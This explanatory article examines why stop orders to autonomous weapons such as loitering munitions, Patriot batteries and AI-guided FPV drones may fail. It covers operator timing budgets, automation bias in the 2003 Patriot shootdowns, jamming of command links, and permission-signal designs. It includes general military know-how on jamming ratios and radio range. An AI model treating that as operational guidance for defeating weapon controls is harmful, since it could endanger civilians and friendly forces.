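# Stopping an autonomous weapon: why a freeze order may fail and what human operators can rely on

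## What a stop order is and what has to go right for it to work

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The operator is the person who activates the weapon, supervises it or can call it off. A stop order is any message or control action the operator uses to try to make an activated weapon stop its attack, such as pressing a switch on a console or sending a coded radio signal to an aircraft forty kilometres away.

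Such weapons already exist, and many contain no artificial intelligence. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cited a count of 49 existing systems that fit its own, nearly identical definition. They include air defences that shoot down incoming rockets, similar systems that protect tanks, and some loitering munitions, which are expendable armed drones that circle over an area until they find a target. Unlike someone who fires a guided missile at a particular building, the user of an autonomous weapon chooses a description of a target, and does not know at activation which object will match it, when, or who will be nearby. The operator may therefore discover a mistake only after activation, when a stop order is the only remedy left.

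Governments have argued over the definition for more than a decade. The US Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses almost the wording given above. On 4 September 2026, a UN expert group in Geneva agreed by consensus on wording that describes a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without intervention by the human operating it. In November a review conference extended the talks by two years, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The word "capable" matters for stopping because a weapon that can attack unaided stays in the category even while an operator is watching it. Aurel Sari adds in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that, in a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the part that identifies a target and the part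 that fires may change from one attack to the next. The part that must receive a stop order may therefore change too.

### Three arrangements of human control

When a human is "in the loop", the machine may find and propose a target, but a human must approve each attack. In supervised operation, where a human is "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and may intervene. When humans are "out of the loop", nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. These arrangements correspond to the three lowest levels of human control on the five-level scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

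Sources use the term "autonomous weapon" differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, whereas the Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as autonomous. The Department's broader usage is better suited to the question of stopping a weapon, because a supervised weapon can attack without human help.

Moving from approval to supervision means that the weapon attacks unless the operator stops it, rather than only when the operator permits it. Suppose the weapon picks the wrong target a hundred times, and in twenty of those cases the operator is distracted, cut off or too slow to act. Under supervision, those twenty cases end in attacks on the wrong target, whereas under approval none of them would.

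Approval can fail too, when the operator says yes without really checking. It also has a military disadvantage, because the same twenty lapses over real targets would let all twenty escape. If the target is a missile heading for a ship, the ship may be lost. Armed forces that choose supervision over approval often do so deliberately, so that the weapon still fires if the operator lapses.

The same weapon can operate under different degrees of human control. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertise most existing types as needing human approval, with an "abort/wave-off" function for calling off a strike. Many of these munitions nonetheless appear to have a latent ability to strike without approval. According to DefenseMirror's *Precision in the Skies*, Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy finds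 and attacks radars autonomously on missions of up to nine hours, while an operator can supervise the company's later Harop remotely and abort its mission. Some loitering munitions have no communication link (INSS, *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*), so nobody can stop them after launch. If a supervised weapon's link fails, nobody can intervene until the link is restored, even though the weapon is still labelled as supervised.

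### One munition at four moments

"Stop" can mean several different instructions for a single loitering munition with a warhead, a camera and a radio link to an operator supervising it from some kilometres away.

Stopping an autonomous weapon is easy before launch. The operator can leave the munition in its tube, or use a physical control to deactivate the weapon without endangering anyone. Deactivation means switching off the weapon's ability to attack until somebody switches it on again.

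While the munition is searching, the orders begin to differ in effect. A freeze demands an immediate halt, but an aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, so engineers have to translate "freeze" into something the machine can do, such as "keep flying and attack nothing". A recall orders the weapon to come back, which may not be possible. A loitering munition, unlike other drones of its size, is not built for recovery, as the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) explains. An override replaces the machine's decision with a human one, which may be to stop the munition or to send it to a different area. Deactivation is still possible in principle, but a deactivated munition carries a warhead and must come down somewhere. Self-destruction, the deliberate destruction of the weapon by its own charge or some other built-in means, determines where the munition ends up but endangers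 whatever lies underneath.

During the final dive, the relevant order is an abort, which breaks off one attack but leaves the weapon active. The entry *ground loitering munition* in Sõnaveeb, an Estonian terminology database, lists the ability to abandon an attack separately from the ability to take on a new assignment. The distinction matters because if an abort leaves target selection switched on, the munition may climb away, search again and choose the same target.

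Operators can abort an attack during the dive, at least in trials. The War Zone reported a test in which an operator named Ayala, aboard a US Marine Corps helicopter, directed a Hero 400EC loitering munition to lock onto floating hulks and metal containers, begin its terminal attack and break off before impact. The crew repeated this over a set of targets. But Ayala had chosen the targets and knew that an abort was coming. An operator who first has to notice that the machine has made a mistake is in a worse position.

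After impact, a stop order is too late to prevent the munition's attack. If the warhead has failed to explode, a disposal team has to deactivate it. If other munitions from the same launch are still searching, the stop order needs to reach them, but the first explosion may be the operator's earliest sign that something is wrong.

### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment at which a stop order can still prevent the harm. It comes earlier than impact, and how much earlier depends on where one stands. Let impact occur at time T. Let m be the time the weapon needs to steer away or disarm, s the time its software needs to process the order, l the delay on the link, and h the time a person needs to notice the error, judge it and act. Then:

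- the order must reach the weapon by T − (m + s);
- it must leave the operator's console by T − (m + s + l);
- the error must be visible to the operator by T − (m + s + l + h).

As an illustration, stopping a munition might take 4.0 seconds: 2.5 for the human, 0.3 for the link, 0.2 for processing and 1.0 for the manoeuvre. INSS gives cruising speeds for loitering munitions of 150 to 600 kilometres per hour. The slowest would travel about 170 metres in 4.0 seconds and the fastest about 670, or 50 and 200 metres in the 1.2 seconds needed for processing and manoeuvre alone. An order that reaches the munition 300 metres from its target can therefore stop it in time at either speed, but an operator who first sees the error at that distance can stop only the slow one.

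Operators of autonomous weapons cannot work out this deadline in advance, because it depends on a target that the weapon has not yet selected. If the weapon takes three seconds from selecting a target to hitting it, and the human chain needs four seconds to stop it, the operator would have to act at least one second before the selection. In that case, the operator can never know what the weapon is attacking while there is still time to prevent it. Supervision is then either nominal or limited to switching everything off on a general suspicion.

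The ICRC notes that human-supervised air defences have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the weapons. It suggests designing these weapons so that they always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene before they start an attack. That would work where the tactical situation allows the wait.

### The four conditions and their product

For a stop order to succeed, four things must go right:

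1. A person decides in time. Somebody sees the error, judges that it is one and acts before the point of no return.
2. The order arrives and the weapon accepts it as genuine.
3. The software carries out the order and ceases the attack.
4. The weapon reaches a safe state, meaning a condition that it can enter and stay in without harming people it should not harm.

The ICRC says effective supervision requires awareness of the situation, enough time, and a way to intervene. These requirements cover the decision to stop and most of the delivery of the order. The software needs a separate requirement because an order can arrive intact and the program can still fail to act on it. The safe state needs one because, as the ICRC warns, an immediate stop can itself do harm. The ICRC's example is a self-driving car that halts at speed on a busy highway.

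Write D for a timely decision, A for arrival and acceptance, O for the software's obedience to the order, and S for the safe state. The chance that a stop order works is then

P(success) = P(D) × P(A given D) × P(O given D and A) × P(S given D, A and O).

With each factor at 95 percent, the chance that a stop works is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81 percent. Nearly one stop in five fails, even though each part of the chain would look reliable in a test report. To bring the whole chain up to 95 percent, each factor would have to reach about 98.7 percent. The product can never exceed its smallest factor. If the order gets through only 60 percent of the time and the other three factors are at 95 percent, the total is 51 percent, and raising those three to 100 percent would only bring it to 60 percent.

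This figure is the chance that the stop order works. Even if the order fails, people may escape harm because the weapon misses, or because a built-in fail-safe shuts it down, without any message, when it meets conditions outside its design. Good design adds safeguards of this kind, and they matter a great deal, but they don't make the stop order more dependable. An operator who is relying on the order needs to know how likely the order itself is to work.

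### Why the calm figures mislead

The formula is exact as long as each factor is a true conditional probability. P(A given D) is the chance that a message gets through when an operator has just decided to stop an attack. The share of test messages that arrive on a quiet afternoon is a different quantity, and it is much easier to measure.

Combat, unlike a test range, degrades people, links and machines together. Jamming, the deliberate drowning-out of radio signals, can cut off the video in which the operator would have seen the error and also block the order to stop. A decoy that misleads the weapon's software may also mislead the operator, who is looking through the same camera. Time pressure rushes the operator's judgement and leaves less time for the console to resend the order. The Department of Defense's definition of a weapon "failure" lists human error, degraded communications, coding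 errors, jamming and decoys among the causes, and in battle several of these can occur at once. Bode and Watts note that advertisements tend to show operators working in clean, orderly surroundings, whereas a soldier with a munition small enough for a backpack will be close to the front, under threat, and more inclined to trust the suggestions on the screen.

Averages can hide how often a stop order fails under stress. Suppose 90 percent of operating time is calm and 10 percent is stressful, and each of the four conditions holds 98 percent of the time in calm and 68 percent of the time under stress. Each condition then holds 95 percent of the time overall, the same figure as before. But if the four are independent within each setting, a stop succeeds 92 percent of the time in calm and 21 percent of the time under stress.

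The average over all hours is 85 percent, slightly better than the 81 percent from simple multiplication, because failures that bunch together leave more occasions on which nothing fails. Clustered failures should worry an operator because the need for a stop order also clusters under stress, when decoys, clutter and haste cause a weapon to pick the wrong target. If half of all the occasions for a stop arise under stress, the success rate falls to 57 percent, and if nearly all of them do, it approaches 21 percent.

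Backups are less useful when failures cluster. If two radios each fail one time in twenty, for unrelated reasons, both will fail together one time in four hundred. But if the same jammer can silence both radios, they fail together whenever somebody switches it on.

### Why armed forces want autonomy where stopping is hardest

When the communications link is good and there is plenty of time, a human can easily approve each attack, and there is not much reason to give the decision up. Autonomy is useful when approval is slow or impossible. The Congressional Research Service reports a belief that autonomous weapons would allow operations where communications are degraded or absent. The Department of Defense waives its extra senior review for some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack has more incoming weapons than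 a human could handle one by one. Similarly, the ICRC observes that civilian engineers often turn to supervision in space and in the deep sea because signal delays rule out direct control.

An autonomous weapon is most useful to a commander when the communication link is poor and the engagement is short, because it needs neither a link nor a quick human decision. A stop order is also more likely to fail in those conditions, since a poor link makes it less likely to arrive and a short engagement makes it less likely that anyone will decide to send it in time.

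Supporters of these weapons make a serious argument that stopping matters less if there are fewer errors to stop. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The rate of unintended engagements (attacks on people or objects that the operator did not mean to attack) is roughly the rate of targeting errors multiplied by the share of errors that nobody stops, so halving either has the same effect. The calculation should use the error rate under jamming and deception, which may not stay low.

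Relying on a human veto looks most reasonable in air defence. The ICRC found in 2019 that existing autonomous weapons mostly protected ships, bases or territory, attacked objects such as missiles, and ran in autonomous mode for limited periods. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept supervision with a veto for defending sites and vehicles with people in them, but treat loitering as a strong reason for tighter human control. Loitering munitions lack most of the limits that make a veto acceptable in defence. The anti-personnel and anti-armour types that Bode and Watts surveyed can stay airborne for 15 minutes to 6 hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. Manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 munitions in the catalogue for use in populated areas.

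## Whether the operator can notice the error and decide in time

Armed forces have supervised automatic air defences for decades, which gives us the longest record of people trying to stop a weapon in time. A battery in supervised operation fires at an approaching object unless an operator intervenes. If the object is a friendly aircraft, someone has to see that the software has mistaken it for a threat, decide to stop the shot and get the order to the launcher.

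### The time budget

The operator's time budget is the distance the object still has to cover before the point of no return, divided by its closing speed, less the delays along the way:

time left = (R − r) / v − (display + recognition + decision + transmission)

Here R is the distance at which the radar first detects the object, r is the object's distance at the point of no return, and v is its closing speed. The display delay is the time the software takes to form a track, label it and show it on the screen. Recognition is the time the operator takes to notice and understand the track, decision is the time the operator takes to judge whether the label is wrong, and transmission is the time the order takes to reach the launcher. If the result is negative, the battery fires before a stop order can arrive.

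An object that closes at 300 metres per second and appears on the radar at 20 kilometres will reach the battery in about 67 seconds. A small drone that flies at 50 metres per second and appears at 1 kilometre will arrive in 20 seconds. The battery must fire before then in both cases. Suppose it must launch an interceptor when the faster object is 6.5 kilometres away, so that the interceptor, averaging 1,000 metres per second, meets it at 5 kilometres. Suppose also that a gun must open fire on the drone at 300 metres, and that display takes 4 seconds, recognition 6, decision 15 and transmission 1.

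| | Fast object | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 300 m/s | 50 m/s |
| Distance at detection | 20 km | 1 km |
| Time until arrival | 67 s | 20 s |
| Time until the battery must fire | 45 s | 14 s |
| Delays | 26 s | 26 s |
| Time left | 19 s | −12 s |

The drone is six times slower but leaves the operator less time, because the radar detects it at a twentieth of the distance. Even an operator who decided instantly would have only 3 seconds to spare. The radar would have to detect the drone at 1.6 kilometres to give the operator the full 26 seconds.

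Sometimes the radar detects nothing. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone hit Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) reports that radar did not pick up the drone and no alarm sounded, so the defenders had no time to react.

The table assumes that the battery holds its fire until the last useful moment. If it fires as soon as the software has labelled the track, the fast object is still 18.8 kilometres away and the interceptor reaches it about 14 seconds later. The operator needs 22 seconds to recognise, decide and transmit, which is too late even if the interceptor can break off in flight. Firing early may leave time for a second shot, but it gives the operator less time to find the mistake.

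Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats the time between a machine's failure and a human's correction as a central element of risk. How much harm the weapon does in the meantime depends largely on limits set before launch.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system used against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

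*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where mistakes about identity are much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot, units were advised to leave the automatic mode off. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an engagement. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, warned about relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper.

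The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" challenge and received no reply. The crew fired a missile, which killed both men in the Tornado.

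The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two times may be measured from different moments, perhaps when the track first appeared and when it was classified as a threat. The British figure has the clearer basis, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his in passing. An operator with a minute has time to make a radio call, but one with less than 10 seconds hardly has time to read the screen.

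Even with a full minute, the crew had little reason to doubt the symbol. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Two identification modes could have revealed a friendly aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes for one of them. The other relied on the Tornado's transponder, which had a fault the aircrew didn't know about.

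US Central Command emphasised the transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side, including the firing doctrine and the training. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

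According to the Ministry, the crew launched the missile themselves. A rule requiring human approval for every shot would therefore not have saved the Tornado, because the crew accepted the computer's label.

Commanders then tried to create time for a second look. Hawley describes how batteries put their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode but kept it from firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18.

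The standby rule reliably prevented firing while it was in force. It failed because the action that lifted it also ordered an attack. A separate command to fire would have given the officer the second look that his commanders wanted. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he did not end the engagement after launch, though it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thinks the board judged him with hindsight.

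### Why the crews believed the screen

US Patriot units made eleven engagements in that campaign, nine against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared those nine missiles with some 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

With a ratio like that, a very reliable system can still be wrong a large share of the times it fires. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, which would look excellent in a test report. Yet two of the eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. An operator deciding whether to stop a shot needs the second figure, the probability that there is no missile when the screen shows one. Crews taught to trust the system had in effect learned to treat that probability as zero.

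Psychologists call this automation bias, which is over-reliance on an automated system. Hawley's 2007 account says that operators with this bias may neglect to monitor the machine or may adopt its recommendation without weighing it. The Patriot display made the second failure easy. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons, and the icon for an anti-radiation missile looks the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or barely meets the criteria.

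Loss of vigilance is a decline in attention during long periods when nothing unusual happens. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The decline in attention lengthens the recognition part of the time budget. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people who monitor automated systems to stay alert, and he has seen the problem get worse when the systems work reliably for a long time, because operators become complacent.

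Situational awareness means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and projecting what will happen next. An alert operator can still lose it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw its track but could not connect it to the coalition aircraft that were returning. Some of that loss had built up over years. An Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), found that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let officers' skills at keeping track of aircraft decline.

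These weaknesses call for different remedies. An alarm may rouse an inattentive operator, but it does not help one who already trusts the icon and may strengthen that trust. Extra information helps an operator who no longer understands the situation, but one who notices the track with five seconds left has no time to use it.

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence does not fall steadily as people learn more about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public who faced no real threat, so the experiment does not show how large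 the bias is in a Patriot crew. The results still give reason to worry that a short familiarisation course could leave operators more trusting than before.

### One operator and many weapons

The time budget so far assumes the operator is free when the alert appears. An operator supervising several weapons may be busy with another one.

Suppose each weapon needs a human check once every five minutes on average, and each check takes 20 seconds, about what recognition and decision took together in the earlier example. Fifteen weapons then fill the operator's entire time. Trouble starts well before that. If alerts arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, the average wait before a check begins is

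wait = 20 × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ)) seconds,

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that checks occupy. With five weapons the wait averages 5 seconds. With ten it averages 20, which is more than the 19 seconds left over for the fast object in the table, and with twelve it reaches 40. An operator who copes comfortably with five weapons may therefore fail with ten, although nothing about the person or the machines has changed.

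Alerts in combat tend to arrive in clusters. If ten weapons encounter the same decoy at the same moment, the operator reaches the last one after three minutes. Scharre also warns that weapons of the same type share the same flaws, so many of them may fail at once.

A single command that stops the whole group would shorten the queue, because the operator would need to recognise the pattern only once. But it would also stop the weapons that are working correctly. This may cause little more than a delay for a group of loitering munitions searching for vehicles, but it could be disastrous for a battery under missile attack. An operator who knows this will hesitate to use the command.

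Automation can also add to the workload it was meant to reduce. Hawley observes that operators of automated systems often have less to do from moment to moment but more indications to watch, because the systems have more components. If a screen is added for each weapon, the operator has more information to monitor and less time to look at each screen.

### When the override is the mistake

People under time pressure also ignore relevant information and make mistakes, and some of their overrides will stop shots that should have gone ahead. A former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics argues in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that handing such decisions to stressed humans is very far from meaningful control. Even a perfectly attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react.

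The article's main example is a 1994 accident that involved no autonomous weapon. American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a nearby radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters into the area, but the colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

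More recently, in December 2024, the highly automated cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s from the American aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. One destroyed an aircraft, whose crew ejected, and the other deactivated before impact, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported, so having a human decide whether to fire had not removed the bias towards trusting the machine.

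Others tried to stop the attack, but their calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) recounts that commanders saw the disaster coming too late for the call to avert it.

Friendly fire also brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in early March, during the 2026 war with Iran. All six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* (Ryan) reports that US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation. That wording suggests a ground battery, but *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* (Israel National News) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the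 three missiles. In September, data from the Congressional Research Service also listed the losses as friendly fire, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). If the Journal is right, a pilot made the error, as with the Black Hawks, and the case tells us little about supervising an automated battery.

These incidents show that human judgement is fallible, but whether a veto is worth having depends on what share of the weapon's intended shots are mistaken. Suppose an operator stops 80 percent of mistaken shots but also 10 percent of correct ones. With the 2003 mix of two friendly aircraft and nine missiles, the operator would save 1.6 aircraft on average and let 0.9 missiles through. If there were 100 missiles and the same two aircraft, the operator would still save 1.6 aircraft but let 10 missiles through. Judging either outcome requires knowing what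 the missiles carry and where they will land, but an operator who is useful in the first situation may well do more harm than good in the second.

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's largely automatic protocol poorly suited to the airspace of 2003, but acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. The batteries had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley also warns that operators who trust the automation too little may hold it back when a mass attack requires a fast response.

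After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Patriot crews shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign. But there is often too little time to request approval when a ballistic missile is incoming, and Hawley concludes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The order did no harm because, by luck, no more ballistic missiles came.

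The 2019 article proposes that people choose the targets and conditions in advance, at a calmer stage, and that engineers prove the weapon identifies targets better than humans do in similar circumstances. The article considers that standard already met for fixed, well-mapped targets. It describes the computer vision of 2019 as too unreliable for identifying moving targets and recommends that humans keep that task. The 2003 figures show how strong the proof would have to be, because one wrong engagement in 20,500 friendly flights was still too many.

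### What better screens and training can do

After 2003 the Army changed the equipment and the training. It added oversight to the chain of firing decisions, and instructors began using scenarios that resembled the shootdowns to teach crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is not always right.

The Army also developed new software and a Fire Coordination Center, a larger command post at battalion level. Until then, two people in a van had conducted the engagement. The center was meant to give the people making the decision a better picture of the airspace, but it had to do so quickly enough to help, because every consultation uses up some of the time they have to decide.

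Evidence that these measures work is thin. The Army field-tested the software and the new centre after training that ended in the summer of 2006. Hawley, whose team observed the preparations, reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions leading to them were "still all-too-frequent". The result is discouraging, but the soldiers had completed their scheduled training without reaching the required performance, so they might have made these errors even with well-designed equipment. Ten years later Hawley was still seeing similar errors in tests of Patriot upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

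The content of training probably matters as much as its length. The Army's own board criticised an emphasis on "rote drills", which made crews fast at routines but left them unprepared for cases that did not fit. The Defense Science Board recommended confusing scenarios that contain surprises. Such exercises address automation bias, because a crew that has seen the computer fail has a reason to check it. However, Hawley notes that extreme situations, where human intervention matters most, are the hardest to reproduce in a simulator.

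Hawley adds that under the Army's personnel practices, crews leave their posts before they become truly proficient. He thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Some of the British recommendations would help without requiring the operator to be more alert. One was to modify the Tornado so that any transponder failure triggers a cockpit warning. Another was to check every aircraft's identification signal after take-off. The Tornado's crew could then have learned of the fault long before a Patriot battery had to interpret the missing signal.

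The simplest measure is to wait before firing, which the British board thought would probably have saved the Tornado. Waiting gives the software time to correct itself and the operator time to ask someone else. For the fast object in the table, a battery could wait up to 19 seconds, but for the drone it would have to fire before the operator had finished deciding.

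## Whether the order reaches the weapon and is accepted as genuine

An operator who decides in time still has to get the order to the weapon. For a loitering munition, the operator uses a switch on a console, which turns the order into a short string of bits. A transmitter sends these by radio, often through a relay such as another aircraft or a satellite. The munition's receiver has to pick the signal out of the background noise. A program on board then checks that the message came from the operator and passes it to the software that controls the attack. If any of these steps fails, the munition continues what it was doing.

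### What blocks the message

A jammer has to overpower the operator's signal at the munition's receiver. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, so the ratio at the receiver is

jamming / signal = (J / P) × (d / j)²

where J and P are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the operator, and j and d are their distances from the munition. If the two transmitters are equally powerful, and the munition is 10 kilometres from the operator and 1 kilometre from the jammer, the jamming is 100 times stronger than the order. The ratio gets worse as the munition approaches a defended target, so the link is usually weakest during the attack itself.

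The munition sends its video to a receiver beside the operator, far from the enemy's jammers, so the video can get through even when jamming blocks the order. The operator may then watch the munition close in on the wrong target without being able to call it off.

Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth also block most radio signals. Over flat ground, an operator with a three-metre antenna can reach a drone about 48 kilometres away if it flies at 100 metres, but only about 20 kilometres away at 10 metres. A drone that descends to attack may therefore lose its link without any enemy interference. At longer distances the operator may need a relay, and damage to the relay cuts off every weapon it serves.

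A stop order is easier to transmit than video because it can be very short. A 32-bit message sent over one second needs about a hundred-thousandth of the data rate of a modest video feed, so a transmitter can put far more energy into each bit. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) proposed using such short codes to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. He calculated that a 12-watt transmitter on a satellite 36,000 kilometres up could send 50 different 32-bit codes, six times each, within ten minutes. His calculation allows for the receiver's own noise but not for jamming.

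Repeating the order also helps. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of arriving, all ten attempts will fail only about one time in a thousand. But one jammer can block all ten, just as it can block backup radios. If it also blocks the munition's acknowledgement, the operator cannot tell whether the order arrived.

### How jamming in Ukraine led to drones that need no link

Both sides in Ukraine rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. A manually flown drone usually crashes when jamming cuts the pilot's link to it. DroneXL (2026) reports that Russian jamming is most severe in the final stretch of the attack. Ukrainian manufacturers responded with terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and a computer on the drone uses the camera picture to steer it into the target.

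The New York Times described one such attack at the end of 2025, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Russian jamming had already caused piloted drones to crash on the way to a building in Borysivka. A pilot called Lipa made the next attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He and a colleague checked the imagery against a map, and Lipa flipped a switch that handed control to the drone. According to a fuller copy of the text, posted as *Ukranian Drones*, the drone lost its connection on the way down, continued without it and exploded against an outer wall. If a civilian had walked up to the building in those last seconds, neither man could have stopped the attack.

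Lipa chose the building, so the Bumblebee was not acting as an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Neither are most of these drones, and DroneXL stresses that a human still finds the target and commits to the strike. But a lost link has the same effect on stopping either kind of weapon, and the period without control is growing. RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report in Le Monde, said the TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres. DroneXL reports that a later system from the same company does so over up to 1,000 metres, against vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour. At 120 kilometres per hour, a drone covers 400 metres in 12 seconds and 1,000 metres in 30, which leaves much more time for the situation around the target to change.

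Some manufacturers offer a way to call off an attack. Mezha describes a module from Dwarf Engineering with a cancel function that makes the drone stop approaching its target at the last moment. Kyiv Post reports that a module from another company can abort missions in mid-flight, but the company also advertises that automatic homing takes over "when communication is lost" and strikes "Alone. Without you." An abort order sent by radio cannot reach the drone once the link is lost, though it is still valuable when the link holds and the pilot changes their mind.

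Evidence about how many of these drones are in use is patchy. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI to find* reports that in mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. Production was already growing, and the institute's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* records that Russian developers had announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a drone that homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it. The head of The Fourth Law, which sells this technology, expected most drones at the front to have similar autonomy within six to nine months, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*. The company also claims two to four times as many hits for about 10 percent more money, but Defence Matters notes that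 nobody has published independent test data.

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it, so it has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones made up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth. The figure covers only one force, but it shows that there is a practical way to counter jamming without giving up control. The cable can carry a stop order until impact if it does not snag or break, but it limits the drone's range and makes large groups awkward to fly.

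Long-range attacks are harder to run by cable. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that, according to Ukrainian security officials, AI took over when drones lost contact with their pilots. In September 2026, an expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that if a drone flew 200 kilometres by itself, an error on the way could endanger friendly forces or civilians. He wanted an operator to guide the drone to the target area first, and expected operators to be needed for years.

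### Continue unless told to stop, or stop unless told to continue

The Bumblebee continued because its designers had it keep attacking unless it received a stop order. The opposite design uses a permission signal, a message that the console repeats for as long as the attack is allowed to continue. The weapon stops attacking when the messages stop arriving. Jamming, which can block a stop order to a weapon like the Bumblebee, can only make this one stop.

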